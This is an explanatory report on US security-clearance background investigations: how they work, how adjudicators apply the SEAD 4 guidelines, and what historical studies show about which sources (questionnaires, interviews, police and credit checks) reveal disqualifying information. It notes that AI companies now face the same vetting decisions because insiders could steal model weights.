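# Which Background Investigation Sources Yield Disqualifying Information

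## The parts of a background investigation

A background investigation is a check of a person's past that a government or employer makes before trusting them with something it needs to protect. In the United States, everyone who applies for a security clearance, which makes a person eligible to see classified information, goes through one. Investigators question the applicant, search police, court and credit records, and talk to people who know the applicant. Since the 1970s, US government researchers have counted how often each source reveals a problem, and how often no other source would have revealed it. Their counts are relevant to any organisation deciding which checks are worth paying for. AI companies now face that decision too, because an insider could steal their model weights, the files of learned numbers that make up a trained AI system.

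The fullest investigation is the one for Top Secret access, and its name has changed twice. Before the federal standards of 2012, it was called the Single Scope Background Investigation (SSBI), and the follow-up for people who already held the clearance was the SSBI-PR, for "periodic reinvestigation". A chart from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA, 2017) matches these to Tier 5 and Tier 5R of a later five-tier scheme. Newer standards reduce the five tiers to three. According to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), a report by Congress's auditors, Top Secret access now falls in the High Tier, together with high-risk public jobs that involve no secrets, while Secret access falls in the Moderate Tier. Agencies are still moving to the new tiers. Continuous vetting, a routine search for new information on people already cleared, has replaced nearly all periodic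 reinvestigations.

### From questionnaire to file

Suppose a defense contractor offers an engineer a job that requires Top Secret access. The offer is conditional, and a federal agency has to sponsor her for the clearance. *Personnel Vetting 101 Applicant Toolkit* (Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the research organisation RAND, describes a process of up to six steps: the conditional offer, a questionnaire with fingerprints, an initial screening, the background investigation, the decision, and enrollment in continuous vetting. Investigators call the engineer the subject.

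She first fills out a questionnaire. For decades this has been the SF-86, which a new form is starting to replace. It covers where she has lived and worked, whom she is close to, where she has traveled abroad, and any arrests, drug use and debts. Her answers guide much of the later work. Investigators use her addresses to determine which police departments to ask, and her job history to determine which supervisors to find.

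The main components of a Top Secret investigation, with the usual place of the work, are these:

| Component | What it consists of | Who does the work, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The subject's own account of her history, contacts and conduct | The subject, online |
| Subject interview | A conversation about the questionnaire and about any issue that has come up since | An investigator, in person or by video |
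| National agency check | A search of federal files, including FBI name and fingerprint records | Desk work |
| Local agency check | A search of police, sheriff and court records where the subject lived, worked or studied | Desk work where the office answers remote requests, otherwise a visit |
| Credit report | A credit bureau's record of debts and payments | Desk work |
| Employer checks | Interviews with supervisors and coworkers, plus personnel records | Mostly fieldwork |
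| Reference interviews | Interviews with listed references, whom the subject names, and developed references, whom the investigator finds through other people | Fieldwork |
| Residence checks | Interviews with neighbors, plus rental or other housing records | Mostly fieldwork |
| Education records | Confirmation of attendance and degrees, sometimes with interviews of teachers or classmates | Mostly desk work |
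| Birth and citizenship records | Confirmation of identity, birth and nationality | Desk work |

GAO reports that DCSA carries out about 95 percent of federal background investigations and that about two dozen other agencies do the rest. Some intelligence and law enforcement agencies add a polygraph examination or a psychological evaluation, but most do not.

The interviews depend much more on the investigator than the desk work does, which is largely a matter of sending the right request to the right office. For the SSBI, the Director of Central Intelligence's *DCID 6/4 Annex B* set the rules for these interviews. The investigator was to meet each source in person and in private, and if only a telephone call was possible, had to explain why in the report. Before the interview ended, the investigator had to tell the source about the Privacy Act of 1974, under which the subject could later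 read the source's statements and learn who made them, unless the source asked for confidentiality. That warning might make a neighbor more careful.

The investigator then asked neighbors and references about the subject's honesty, finances, drinking, drug use, trouble with the police, foreign contacts and loyalty. Employers were asked much the same questions, and also whether the subject followed company rules, protected confidential information and could be rehired. If a source reported something bad, the investigator was to find out how serious and how recent it was, who else could confirm it, and whether the source had a grudge against the subject. The investigator ended each reference interview by asking for more names, which is how investigators find developed references.

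The subject interview covers the same topics but gives the subject a chance to explain. Under the annex, investigators were to get her version of every issue that had surfaced so far and note any sign that she was contradicting herself. Around 1980, some agencies treated the interview as optional, and at least one held it only to clear up allegations.

Initial High Tier investigations averaged 82 days in the third quarter of fiscal year 2026, according to the *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) from the Performance Accountability Council, which runs the current reform of federal vetting. An agency that cannot wait that long may let the engineer start work after a preliminary decision, based on her questionnaire and a first round of checks against sources the council calls "high yield".

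Figures from 2017 suggest that the first round of checks can miss problems that the full investigation finds. *Security Clearance Denial Rates* (Jones, 2026), an article for a job site that serves cleared workers, takes them from a letter to Congress by the Defense Security Service, DCSA's predecessor. Part of the letter covered 486 contractor employees who were denied a clearance that year. Of these, 165 had earlier received an interim clearance, and for 151 of those 165, the full investigation found problems that they had not disclosed and the initial checks had not caught. Because all 165 were eventually denied, the figures don't show how many interim clearances turned out to be sound. Jones also doesn't identify which part of the full investigation found the problems.

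### Adjudication

The finished report goes to an adjudicator, an official outside the investigation, who grants or denies the clearance. This decision is called adjudication, as is a later decision to revoke the clearance.

Adjudicators across the government apply the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence acting as head of clearance policy, and the guidelines were still in force in 2026. There are thirteen of them:

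- allegiance to the United States
- foreign influence, such as relatives or property abroad that someone could use as leverage
- foreign preference, meaning conduct that favors another country over the United States
- sexual behavior that is criminal, reckless or open to blackmail
- personal conduct, which includes lying to investigators
- finances, chiefly unpaid debts and unexplained wealth
- excessive drinking
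- illegal drug use and the misuse of prescription drugs or other substances
- psychological conditions that can impair judgment
- criminal conduct, whether or not it led to a charge
- mishandling of classified or other protected information
- outside activities that conflict with security duties, such as work for a foreign government
- misuse of computer systems

Each guideline explains the concern, lists conditions that "may be disqualifying", and lists mitigating conditions, which could lessen or remove the concern.

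Debt is a good example because it figures in more denials than anything else in the 2017 letter, the only breakdown that exists. Of the letter's 486 denials, 378 cited finances, often alongside other guidelines. Suppose the credit report shows that the engineer stopped paying her credit cards two years ago. A history of unmet obligations is a potentially disqualifying condition. It counts in her favor if she lost her job or had a medical emergency and behaved responsibly in the circumstances, if she started a repayment plan herself and has kept to it, or if credit counseling is clearly working. The same credit report looks much worse if she could have paid and chose not to, or if she left the debts off her questionnaire.

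The adjudicator then looks beyond the single issue to the person as a whole, which official documents call the whole-person concept. SEAD 4 lists nine factors to weigh, including how serious, frequent and recent the conduct was, how old the person was, why she did it, whether someone could use it to pressure her, and how likely she is to do it again. The adjudicator considers favorable as well as unfavorable information and makes a judgment rather than calculating a score, so two careful adjudicators could presumably judge the same file differently. The adjudicator must resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security.

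Very few facts settle a case by themselves. The Bond Amendment of 2008 forbids agencies to clear anyone who is a current unlawful user of controlled drugs or an addict, and allows no waiver. For some especially restricted categories of information, it also bars anyone who has served at least a year in prison on a sentence of more than a year, was dishonorably discharged from the military, or has been declared mentally incompetent by a court or agency. Agencies can waive those three bars. Refusing to complete the forms, sit for the interview or answer truthfully will also "normally" end in a denial.

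Instead of granting a clearance outright or denying it, an adjudicator may approve someone with a warning or on conditions such as regular financial statements or counseling sessions. SEAD 4 also lets the government clear someone whose investigation lacked a whole component, such as the employment checks or the subject interview, as a recorded exception called a "deviation".

### Issues and denials

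Issue information (called "adverse" or "derogatory" in older studies) is anything that bears on a possible security concern. Disqualifying information is the much smaller part that leads to the denial of a clearance.

The DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980) measured how often investigations found adverse information and how often agencies then decided against the subject. The committee served the Director of Central Intelligence, who then headed the US intelligence agencies. Its working group examined 5,204 investigations that ten agencies had adjudicated between October 1978 and January 1979, and found adverse information in 1,261 of them, or 24 percent. The agencies resolved 254 cases against the subject, which the survey defined as denying the clearance or deciding, because of the investigation's findings, not to hire the person. Those cases were 5 percent of the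 total and 20 percent of those with adverse information.

The 1,261 cases also include 412 that the working group put into six milder or easily verified categories, such as a foreign spouse, a juvenile record, minor traffic offenses or having once experimented with drugs. Excluding them lowers the share of cases with adverse information from 24 to 16 percent.

What happened next depended heavily on the sort of issue. The group recorded up to four adverse items per case, and for each sort of item it worked out how often the case went against the subject:

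| Adverse item | Times recorded | Resolved against |
|---|---|---|
| Current abuse of drugs other than marijuana | 16 | 14 |
| Current marijuana use | 48 | 34 |
| Adult felony | 22 | 9 |
| Refusal to pay debts, financial irresponsibility | 95 | 22 |
| Minor traffic violations only | 115 | 5 |

The numbers are small, and a person with both a speeding ticket and a drug habit counts in two rows, so one cannot tell from the table how any single issue affected a case. Still, the differences between rows are large enough to matter for judging sources. A police check that finds mostly traffic offenses will look productive if one counts issues, even though it leads to very few denials.

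Outcomes also varied by agency. One of the ten found adverse information about 243 people and decided against 4 of them, while another found it about 52 and decided against all of them. The working group could not fully explain the differences, but suggested that some agencies held themselves to higher standards, drew different applicants or investigated differently.

Standards also change over time. In the 1980 survey, homosexual conduct appeared 30 times, and 23 of those entries were in cases decided against the subject, a higher rate than for felonies. SEAD 4 now forbids any adverse inference from sexual orientation alone. The older yield figures therefore include some findings that would no longer be a reason to deny a clearance.

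Recent denial rates are harder to find because the US government publishes no single current one. The closest figure, which Jones takes from a DCSA review of fiscal year 2021, is 1,810 denials and revocations among 836,461 Defense Department cases, or about 0.2 percent. It combines first-time denials with revocations, and the cases include alerts about people who already held clearances and decisions unrelated to clearances, so it is not really a rate for applicants.

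The last official table to name individual agencies is from fiscal year 2015. Denial rates were 8.5 percent for the CIA, 6.1 percent for the National Security Agency and 0.1 percent for the FBI. The FBI's rate is so low partly because the bureau can drop applicants at an earlier suitability review, and those cases are not counted as clearance denials. Other cases lapse. In slides for contractors, DCSA (2021) listed 180,800 adjudications, of which about 149,300 ended favorably. The rest included denials, cases over which the agency had lost jurisdiction, and cases in which it took no action.

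One modern figure does resemble the 1980 finding, but is more lopsided. Between 2012 and 2018, Defense Department adjudicators handled 46,985 cases that involved a psychological issue. They denied or revoked 12 clearances on that ground alone and 380 where there were also other concerns, together less than 1 percent of the cases.

Even official counts can be unreliable. GAO checked 305 clearance statistics from seven agencies for one quarter of 2024 and found that 63 percent were inaccurate or incomplete. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, for instance, reported adjudicating 839 Top Secret clearances for contractors that quarter, but GAO found 142 in the agency's case records.

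## How studies measure what each source contributes

Researchers measure what a source contributes by reviewing case files. They list the problems each investigation found and mark which sources reported each one. A drunk-driving arrest, for example, might appear on the questionnaire, in the police record and in an interview with a neighbor, or only in the police record. With enough files, researchers can calculate several measures of a source's contribution, and these can rank the same sources very differently.

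### Total yield, unique yield and denials

Total yield is the share of cases in which a source gave issue information, out of all the cases in which investigators contacted it. It includes information that other sources also gave. Unique yield counts only information that the sources used for comparison did not give. Those may be the subject alone or every other source, and the figure means little unless the reader knows which. A source's contribution to denials is the share of denied cases in which it supplied information behind the decision or, by a stricter measure, in which it alone supplied that information.

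Suppose an agency investigates 1,000 applicants, and for every one of them it runs a police check and interviews coworkers. These numbers are invented:

| | Police check | Coworker interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants about whom the source gave issue information | 120 | 30 |
| Total yield | 12% | 3% |
| Of those, applicants who had not disclosed it themselves | 2 | 20 |
| Unique yield compared with the subject | 0.2% | 2% |
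| Of those, applicants about whom no other source reported it | 1 | 8 |
| Unique yield compared with every other source | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| Denials that depended on this source alone | 0 | 3 |

By total yield, the police check is four times as productive as the coworker interviews, but 118 of the 120 applicants had already admitted what the police reported. Coworkers rarely had anything bad to report, and when they did, the applicant had usually not disclosed it. If the agency ranked the two sources by total yield and dropped the coworker interviews, it would clear three people whom it now denies.

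Unique yield can mislead too, especially if an agency uses it to drop several sources at once. Suppose that at another agency, police checks and FBI fingerprint searches reveal the same 50 arrests, and no other source does. Each has a unique yield of zero compared with all the other sources. The agency could drop either one without losing any arrests, but dropping both would lose all 50. So it also helps to test sources in groups, as some of the studies did.

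### The 1977 pilot

In 1977, the DCI Security Committee was hearing conflicting claims about how thorough an investigation had to be, and thought most decisions about thoroughness rested on cost or intuition. Its working group ran a pilot study of 1,612 cases at five agencies. Over two months, adjudicators filled in a sheet for each case they handled, with a row for each type of source and a column for each year of the subject's past. Where a source had reported a problem, they entered a code for it.

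The group called each kind of problem in a case a "bit". Three drug arrests in a case counted as one bit, no matter how many sources reported them. The group set aside 127 cases with only minor information and analyzed the remaining 300, which contained 365 bits. Of these 300 cases, 42 had ended in denial.

Some of the coding rules overstated what weak sources contributed. In one example from the instructions, an applicant had lost a job for stealing from petty cash. If the supervisor reported the theft and a neighbor knew only about the firing, the adjudicator was to credit both with reporting a theft. Other rules understated the subject's unique yield, because the group set aside juvenile arrests and experimental drug use that only the subject had revealed.

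To compare two sources, the group sorted the bits by whether one source, the other, or both had reported them. It compared groups of sources the same way, but the result depended on whether it counted bits or cases. In the denied cases, 5 of the 70 bits came only from education checks, residence checks and references. But in each of those cases, the remaining sources had found something else that counted toward the denial. The group concluded that none of the 42 denials had depended on education, residence or reference checks alone. This conclusion assumes that the adjudicators would still have denied the clearances without those 5 bits, which the pilot didn't test.

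### The 1980 survey and the productivity index

The committee's 1980 survey expanded the pilot to ten agencies. Adjudicators now filled in a machine-readable card, ranking up to four adverse items, or "factors", by seriousness. For each factor, they marked every source that had reported it, how many years back the investigation had to go to find it, and whether the subject had admitted it, concealed it or not been asked. They recorded 1,730 factors, 409 of them in cases resolved against the subject.

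The card separated sources that the pilot had combined, such as an employer's records and interviews with people who worked there. It still counted each type of source only once per case, so visits to five neighbors counted as one residence check. The working group knew that some agencies contacted more people than others, but had no figures on the difference. Agencies also selected cases differently. One submitted every fifth case, and another submitted only cases of applicants for officer-level jobs.

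The survey measures contribution to denials only loosely. When a case was resolved against the subject, the survey counted every factor in it as "resolved against", including those that mattered little. For example, the table of issues in the last section lists five records of minor traffic violations in such cases, and in at least three of them the adjudicator had ranked another factor as more serious.

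The group also had to deal with the fact that agencies used some sources much more than others. It did this with a "productivity index":

**Productivity index = a source's share of all citations ÷ its share of all checks made**

A citation is one source reporting one factor. In the survey's own example, agencies interviewed the subject in 2,646 cases, and these interviews made up 4.5 percent of the 58,798 checks of all kinds. They accounted for 374 of the 2,803 citations, or 13.34 percent. Dividing 13.34 by 4.5 gives an index of 2.96. An index of 1 means that a source's share of citations equals its share of checks.

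The index also equals a source's citation rate divided by the average rate. Subject interviews produced about 14 citations per 100 checks, compared with an average of a little under 5 per 100, so their rate was about three times the average.

The group calculated a second index from the 773 citations in which only one source reported a factor. Subject interviews supplied 156 of these, or 20.18 percent, for a unique index of 4.48. Each index compares the source with a different average, and the average for unique citations is much lower, so a source's unique index can be higher than its overall index even though unique citations are only some of its total.

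Because the index is relative, counting the other sources differently changes a source's index even if that source reveals the same information. The group counted four parts of the national agency check as separate checks, which together made up a third of all checks. If it had counted them as one check, with the same citations, the subject interview's index would have fallen from 2.96 to about 2.2. The index is useful for ranking the sources in one table, but it can't be compared with an index from another study. The survey's table also mistakenly gives the search of Office of Personnel Management (OPM) files an index of 1.56 for cases resolved against the subject. That number is the search's percentage of citations, and dividing it by the search's percentage of checks gives an index of 0.18.

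A more serious problem is that the index pools agencies that investigated different people and judged them differently. Two groups, the FBI's applicants for special agent and the CIA cases that included a polygraph, made up only 9 percent of the sample but 48 percent of the cases resolved against the subject. The FBI decided against all 52 people about whom it had adverse information. A source that these two agencies relied on will seem effective at producing denials, partly because the adjudicators were strict or because of the kind of people who applied.

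### The studies of 1991 and 1996

The Director of Central Intelligence's next evaluation, *Evaluation of DCID 1/14 Investigative Requirements*, came out in 1991. DCID 1/14 was the directive that set investigative standards for access to specially restricted intelligence. The evaluation is known through Carney's *SSBI Source Yield* (1996), which describes it as a similar study carried out in 1990 and cites only one of its figures. The questionnaire gave issue information in 57 percent of cases, close to the 60 percent in Carney's own sample. Carney doesn't describe the 1990 sample or how its reviewers counted, so it is hard to know how much weight the agreement deserves.

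Carney worked at PERSEREC, the Defense Department's personnel security research center. A 1995 executive order had called for common investigative standards, and officials wanted to know what they would lose if the SSBI covered the last seven years of a person's life instead of ten. Five experienced adjudicators reviewed 1,101 files from the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Reconnaissance Office (which runs US spy satellites) and OPM. They dropped 73 files in which the main source of information was not a standard part of the investigation, leaving 1,028.

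Carney's team stayed together throughout, which should have made its coding more consistent than in 1980, when each agency's own adjudicators filled in the cards. But the team didn't draw a random sample. At some agencies it took the most recent cases, and at others it took every case that qualified. Carney acknowledges that one cannot calculate confidence intervals from such a sample, but argues that its size makes the findings "fairly robust". A large sample reduces the effect of chance, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative choice of files.

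The team recorded up to three issues per case and separated two kinds of information that the pilot would have treated alike. Information was "material" if it was enough to prove that the issue existed, and "corroborative" if it confirmed the issue without first-hand evidence. In the petty cash example, the supervisor's account could be material, while the neighbor's would be corroborative at best. Carney added the two kinds to get total yield.

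For unique yield, Carney counted the cases in which a source gave issue information that the subject had not disclosed. The 1980 survey used a stricter test, which required that no other source had reported the factor. If an employer and a former spouse both revealed a drinking problem that the subject had hidden, Carney counted both. This seems to have happened often, because Carney's counts of undisclosed information total 369 across all sources, but the subject withheld material information in only 187 cases. On average, about two sources reported the information in each of these cases, so dropping one of them might have lost no information.

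### The 2001 study of reinvestigations

PERSEREC's next study looked at people who already held Top Secret clearances. *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) reports that six experienced adjudicators and investigators reviewed 4,721 periodic reinvestigations from the same four agencies. They looked for "issue-relevant information", meaning information relevant to establishing an issue of possible current concern. According to the summary in PERSEREC's *Selected Reports*, they also recorded whether a source gave mitigating information, which earlier studies had not counted. A count of adverse facts leaves out a supervisor's explanation that an employee's debts came from a medical emergency, even though that explanation may settle the case.

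The 2001 study also measured how well sources worked in combination. The questionnaire, subject interview and credit report together flagged 87 to 95 percent of the files that contained any issue-relevant information, depending on the agency, and 92 to 100 percent of those on which the agency took action. Like the pilot's finding about denials, these percentages count cases, so a file counts as flagged if the three sources revealed a modest debt, even if only a coworker reported something much worse. That may be good enough if the agency investigates every flagged file further, because it will probably interview the coworker anyway, but an agency that stops after the three sources will know only about the debt.

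### What the percentages are percentages of

A yield of 10 percent means something different in each study:

| Study | Cases or items in the denominator | Comparison for unique yield |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 pilot | Bits of significant information, or denied cases | The other source or group in each comparison |
| 1980 survey | Adverse factors, or factors in cases resolved against the subject; for the index, also all checks made | Every other source |
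| Carney | Cases with issues in which investigators contacted the source | The subject |
| 2001 study, for combined sources | Reinvestigations with issue-relevant information, or those that led to action | All the remaining sources |

Carney's percentages are the easiest to misread because the team sampled only people who had issues. The sample was also limited to people aged 28 or older who had never been investigated before, so that the full ten-year SSBI would apply to them. Local agency checks gave issue information in 30 percent of these cases and undisclosed information in 3.3 percent, but these are not the rates an agency would see if it checked every applicant.

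If 24 percent of applicants have issues, as in the 1980 survey, then 30 percent of applicants with issues is about 7 percent of all applicants, and 3.3 percent of those with issues is about 0.8 percent of all applicants, or 8 in 1,000. This is only an illustration, because the two studies covered different people and may have defined issues differently. It also doesn't cover younger applicants, whose problems may turn up in different places.

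The denominator also differs by source. Investigators contacted employers in 1,005 of Carney's cases but obtained medical records in only 219, presumably those where they already had a reason to look. The medical records contained issue information in 64 percent of those 219 cases. An agency that requested everyone's medical records would surely see a much lower rate.

PERSEREC reports that most files in the 2001 sample had no issue-relevant information and that fewer than 5 percent led to any action. But the people in the sample had already passed at least one investigation and held a clearance, so both issues and actions are probably more common among first-time applicants.

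Carney's study can't show what share of all denials each source produces, which is what an employer would most like to know. The team recorded outcomes only for a subset of cases in which neither the questionnaire nor the subject interview had given material information about the first issue listed. There were 187 such cases, and the team located 177 of them in time. Of these, 43 had ended in denial and 2 in resignation, while 16 were still pending. In 46 of the subset's cases, all from the CIA, the material evidence came from a polygraph examination, so the subject was still the source. The team did not record how the other 841 cases ended, including many in which the subjects had disclosed serious problems themselves.

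## Questionnaires and interviews with the applicant

In Carney's sample of people with issues, the questionnaire and the subject interview together gave issue information in 81 percent of cases. The yield studies count the two as separate sources, but investigators use them as one procedure, in which the subject writes an account of her life and an investigator then questions her about it.

### How the form and the interview work together

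The SF-86 calls mostly for verifiable facts. The engineer applying for Top Secret access lists ten years of addresses and jobs, then answers yes-or-no questions about possible problems. Many of the questions cover the last seven years, and a few cover her whole life. If she answers yes, she must give dates, amounts and circumstances.

*The Investigative Interview* (Bosshardt, DuBois and colleagues, 1988) described how investigators at five federal agencies used such forms. At the Defense Investigative Service, an investigator spent 5 to 30 minutes checking the subject's form and credit records for gaps, contradictions and possible issues. The investigator then drafted questions or a list of topics and went over them with a supervisor.

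The interview took place in a private office, ideally with no desk between the two chairs. The investigator first told the subject that other people would be contacted, that honesty was important and that the adjudicator would consider the whole person. They went through the form together, focusing on anything missing or inconsistent, and then covered a standard list of topics. The Defense Investigative Service had its investigators ask four to seven short, direct questions on each topic and finish with a summarizing question. Other agencies preferred open-ended questions.

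Suppose the engineer's form shows that she left one job in March and started the next in September. The investigator asks what she did in between. If she was traveling, the investigator asks where she went and whom she met, or if her employer fired her, why and who else knows about it. Either answer may lead to new people to interview or records to request, so some of the information that the studies credit to employers or police began with something the subject said.

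### Why people disclose

Anyone who knowingly lies on the form or to the investigator commits a federal crime that carries up to five years in prison. The more immediate risk for most applicants is losing the clearance. Under SEAD 4, deliberately leaving out a relevant fact can be disqualifying even if the fact itself would not have been. An applicant who leaves something out can improve her position by correcting the omission promptly and in good faith, before anyone confronts her with the facts.

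Candor also helps with some of the underlying problems. For example, applicants can mitigate concerns about past drug use by acknowledging it and showing that they have stopped. On the SF-86, the government promises not to use truthful answers about drugs as evidence against the applicant in a criminal case.

Record checks also give applicants a reason to be candid. An applicant gains little by hiding a bankruptcy or an arrest if she knows that an investigator will pull her credit report and ask the local police about her. This incentive is much weaker for conduct that left no record and that few people saw.

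Data from the DCI Security Committee's 1980 survey fit this account but can't prove it. Outside the polygraph cases, 17 percent of the problems that subjects admitted, and 24 percent of those they falsified, were in cases that the agencies resolved against them. Adjudicators may have rewarded candor, but people may also lie more often about serious problems, which would produce the same gap.

Adjudicators in the survey recorded falsification as a separate problem 114 times, and in 96 of those cases they ranked another problem as more serious. Neither the survey nor Carney's study asked subjects why they had disclosed or concealed anything.

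### What the interview adds to the form

Carney's team found issue information on the questionnaire in 617 of 1,028 cases, or 60 percent. The interview gave issue information in 436 of the 1,008 cases with a recorded result, or 43 percent. The questionnaire had already revealed the issue in about half of those 436 cases, so adding the interview raised the share of cases with issue information from 60 to 81 percent.

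Some of the people behind the 21-point gain probably hid something on the form and then confessed in person. Others may have misread a question, or the form may not have covered the matter, or it may have happened after they signed. Carney doesn't separate these cases, so one can't tell how much of the gain a better-written form would have captured without an interview.

The 81 percent may be too high, because the sample included only people with known issues. If a subject concealed a problem and no other source reported it, the case looked clean and never entered the sample. If there were 200 such people for every 1,028 in the study, the share who disclosed would fall from 81 percent to about 68 percent. The 200 is invented and nobody knows the real number, but including these people could only lower the share.

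Subjects also seem to have disclosed many old issues. Of the undisclosed issues that supervisors and coworkers reported, 96 percent came to light within the previous seven years, compared with 91 percent of all the issues they reported, including those the subject had already disclosed. Most other sources showed a similar difference. Carney suggests that people were disclosing "old, long dormant issues", which were presumably easier to admit. A count of disclosures therefore makes subjects look somewhat more forthcoming about current problems than they are.

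### Admitted, falsified or not asked

Carney's figures don't distinguish a subject who lied from one who was never asked. The 1980 survey did, for 1,687 adverse items. The adjudicators marked no response for 141 of them. Of the other 1,546, subjects admitted 800 (52 percent) and falsified 361 (23 percent), and nobody had asked them about 385 (25 percent). Subjects admitted 69 percent of the items they were asked about.

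Every subject had filled in a personal history form. For some that was the only contact, while others also had an interview, either with a trained investigator or with someone such as a personnel officer or company commander. The table leaves out polygraph cases and items with no recorded response:

| Contact with the subject | Cases | Items admitted | Items falsified | Items not asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
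| Form only | 2,231 | 257 (33%) | 273 (36%) | 238 (31%) |
| Form and interview by a non-investigator | 1,484 | 199 (66%) | 33 (11%) | 68 (23%) |
| Form and interview by a trained investigator | 1,162 | 175 (60%) | 41 (14%) | 74 (26%) |

Subjects falsified slightly more items than they admitted when they had only a form to fill out, but they admitted more than four items for every one they falsified when a trained investigator was involved. The pattern was much the same among people no agency had investigated before.

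The agencies didn't assign interviews at random, and each had its own procedures and its own kind of applicant, so this is weaker evidence for interviews than it looks. The number of cases in each row helps show how much the interview itself might explain. Per 100 cases, subjects falsified about 12 items when there was only a form and between 3 and 4 when an investigator interviewed them. Admissions rose by much less, from between 11 and 12 to 15. If interviews had simply turned lies into admissions among similar people, admissions should have risen by about as much as falsifications fell.

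The rest of the drop may have occurred because the agencies that used investigators had applicants with fewer problems, or because their other checks caught fewer lies. The survey data don't show which. They do suggest that interviews bring out more admissions, but the difference between 33 and 60 percent probably exaggerates the effect.

The evidence is also less clear than the working group's conclusion that professional interviewers "tend to be more productive". Trained investigators obtained slightly more admissions per 100 cases, 15 compared with 13. But subjects admitted a higher share of items, and falsified a lower share, when personnel officers or commanders interviewed them. The group said it could not explain why the cases with these untrained interviewers differed so much from the cases with only a form.

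Drug experimentation, which leaves few records, provides better evidence that the interview matters. Two agencies with intensive interview programs handled 13 percent of the survey's cases but accounted for 116 of the 195 in which adjudicators cited drug experimentation. The working group thought differences in interviewing probably explained why the other agencies found so little of it. However, one of the two also used the polygraph, and the two agencies' applicants may have differed from those at other agencies.

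The most useful finding for anyone designing an interview is that nobody had asked the subject about many of the problems. In cases that the agencies resolved against the subject after an interview by a trained investigator, the adjudicators recorded a response for 105 items. Nobody had asked the subject about 40 of these (38 percent). Some of the problems may have surfaced only after the interview, and others, such as poor judgment, are hard to ask about. But the working group was surprised that finances and health were among the topics most often left out, and it recommended that even professional interviews cover more topics.

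The interview contributed to many adverse decisions but was rarely the only source. Interviews without a polygraph revealed 83 of the 409 items in cases resolved against the subject. They were the only source for 15 or 18 of those 83 (about 4 percent of all 409), depending on which of the survey's tables one uses, so other sources also reported most of the serious problems that subjects admitted in an interview.

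### Do subjects understate their problems?

A subject can disclose an issue and still make it sound minor. In Carney's study, the subject "consistently under-reported the severity of the issue" in 93.3 percent of denied cases.

The team rated the severity of each issue on a five-point scale, from 1 (not worth noting) to 5 (would probably lead to automatic disapproval). The reviewers used the same scale to rate how serious each source's information made the issue appear. In the 45 cases that ended in denial or resignation, the severity suggested by the subject matched the severity suggested by other sources in only 3 cases (6.7 percent). The subject understated the problem in the other 42.

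These 45 cases come from the subset that Carney's team reviewed a second time, which excluded everyone who had given material information about the first issue on the questionnaire or in the interview. The finding that the remaining subjects said too little therefore follows from how they were selected. The cases had also ended badly, so most of the issues were serious and subjects had plenty of room to understate them.

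The subset includes the CIA's polygraph cases, and leaving those out reduces the number of denials and resignations from 45 to 25. In the 20 excluded cases, the subject eventually gave material information, but to the polygraph examiner. Carney doesn't recalculate the severity figure for the remaining 25.

A fair test would compare the subject's account with the other evidence in a random sample of cases with issues, including those in which the subject had disclosed the problem early. Carney's team rated no cases outside the subset, so the data show only that at least 42 of the 1,028 subjects, about 4 percent, understated a problem in a case that ended in denial or resignation. The true number could be much higher.

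Carney's advice was to "listen to the Subject, but investigate with other sources". That remains sensible, though the 93.3 percent is poor support for it. The 45 cases are a better reason, because the agencies might well have cleared many of those people if the investigation had stopped after the questionnaire and interview.

### What makes an interview work

In 1988, Bosshardt and colleagues found few studies of clearance interviews. In one, from 1981, the Defense Investigative Service concluded that the subject interview produced derogatory information that a traditional investigation did not. In another, John E. Reid and Associates, a firm that trains interviewers, reported that its interview obtained more admissions than polygraph screening did, but the study was informal and the firm had an interest in the result.

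With so little direct evidence, Bosshardt and colleagues turned to research on job interviews and surveys. The most consistent finding was that interviewers should ask everyone the same questions, which made job interviews considerably more reliable and better at predicting performance. The research also supported asking people at the start to commit to complete and accurate answers, interviewing them in private and taking notes. Investigators at the five agencies already insisted on privacy, but they took few notes. Telephone interviews often worked as well as in-person ones, and cost less.

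These results may not fully apply to clearance interviews. A job interviewer usually wants to learn how well someone will perform, and the applicant is eager to talk about her strengths. A clearance investigator wants her to talk about things that could keep her from getting the job. Bosshardt and colleagues warned about this difference and called for research on clearance interviews.

They also reviewed whether interviewers can tell when someone is lying, and found that people did only slightly better than chance. Vague or implausible answers were a better sign of deception than gestures, facial expressions or tone of voice, and interviewers did better if they already knew the person. Investigators at the agencies still watched for nonverbal signs. This evidence suggests that employers can expect to learn more from specific questions with checkable answers than from an interviewer's impression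 of honesty.

That caution also applies to written tests. In a 2019 review of psychological screening for Defense Department applicants, PERSEREC researchers judged from published research and interviews with experts that people would probably misrepresent themselves because so much depended on the result. They did not measure how often people lied. They recommended limiting any expansion of screening to the highest-risk groups and including a check for deceptive answers.

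Private employers had little experience with such interviews in 1988. Bosshardt and colleagues contacted ten companies that did national security work or had valuable secrets in competitive industries, including Boeing, Honeywell and Cray Research. None reported holding its own investigative interviews when hiring for sensitive positions, though two declined to discuss the subject. One company had given them up as too expensive, slow and unproductive. Another, a supercomputer maker, had never done its own personnel screening because it thought its technology changed too quickly for stolen information to be useful.

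### Problems that employers know about but don't report

The questionnaire and interview give investigators information at one point in time. After that, the Defense Department expects clearance holders to report certain events in their own lives, and supervisors, commanders and security managers to pass on what they learn. *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), a PERSEREC study, tested how often serious events reached the department's main security database.

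The team took events from five other military and law enforcement data sources, most of them from 2014 to 2017. It matched the people by Social Security number and looked for a related incident report in the security database. A report counted only if it concerned a relevant guideline, such as criminal conduct for an arrest. For most events, it also had to fall within one, two or six months.

The headline result is that between 65 and 99 percent of events went unreported. The upper figures are misleading, because they come from counting only reports made within one month and under one particular guideline. With the most generous match, which accepts any relevant guideline and the longest period, the results were these:

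| Event | Number | Share with no related incident report |
|---|---|---|
| Positive military drug test | 64,918 | 91% |
| Arrest flagged by continuous vetting | 687 | 86% |
| Alleged sexual assault | 9,523 | 81% |
| Discharge for criminal misconduct | 27,368 | 80% |
| Army criminal investigation | 78,484 | 66% |
| Discharge for drugs | 20,875 | 65% |

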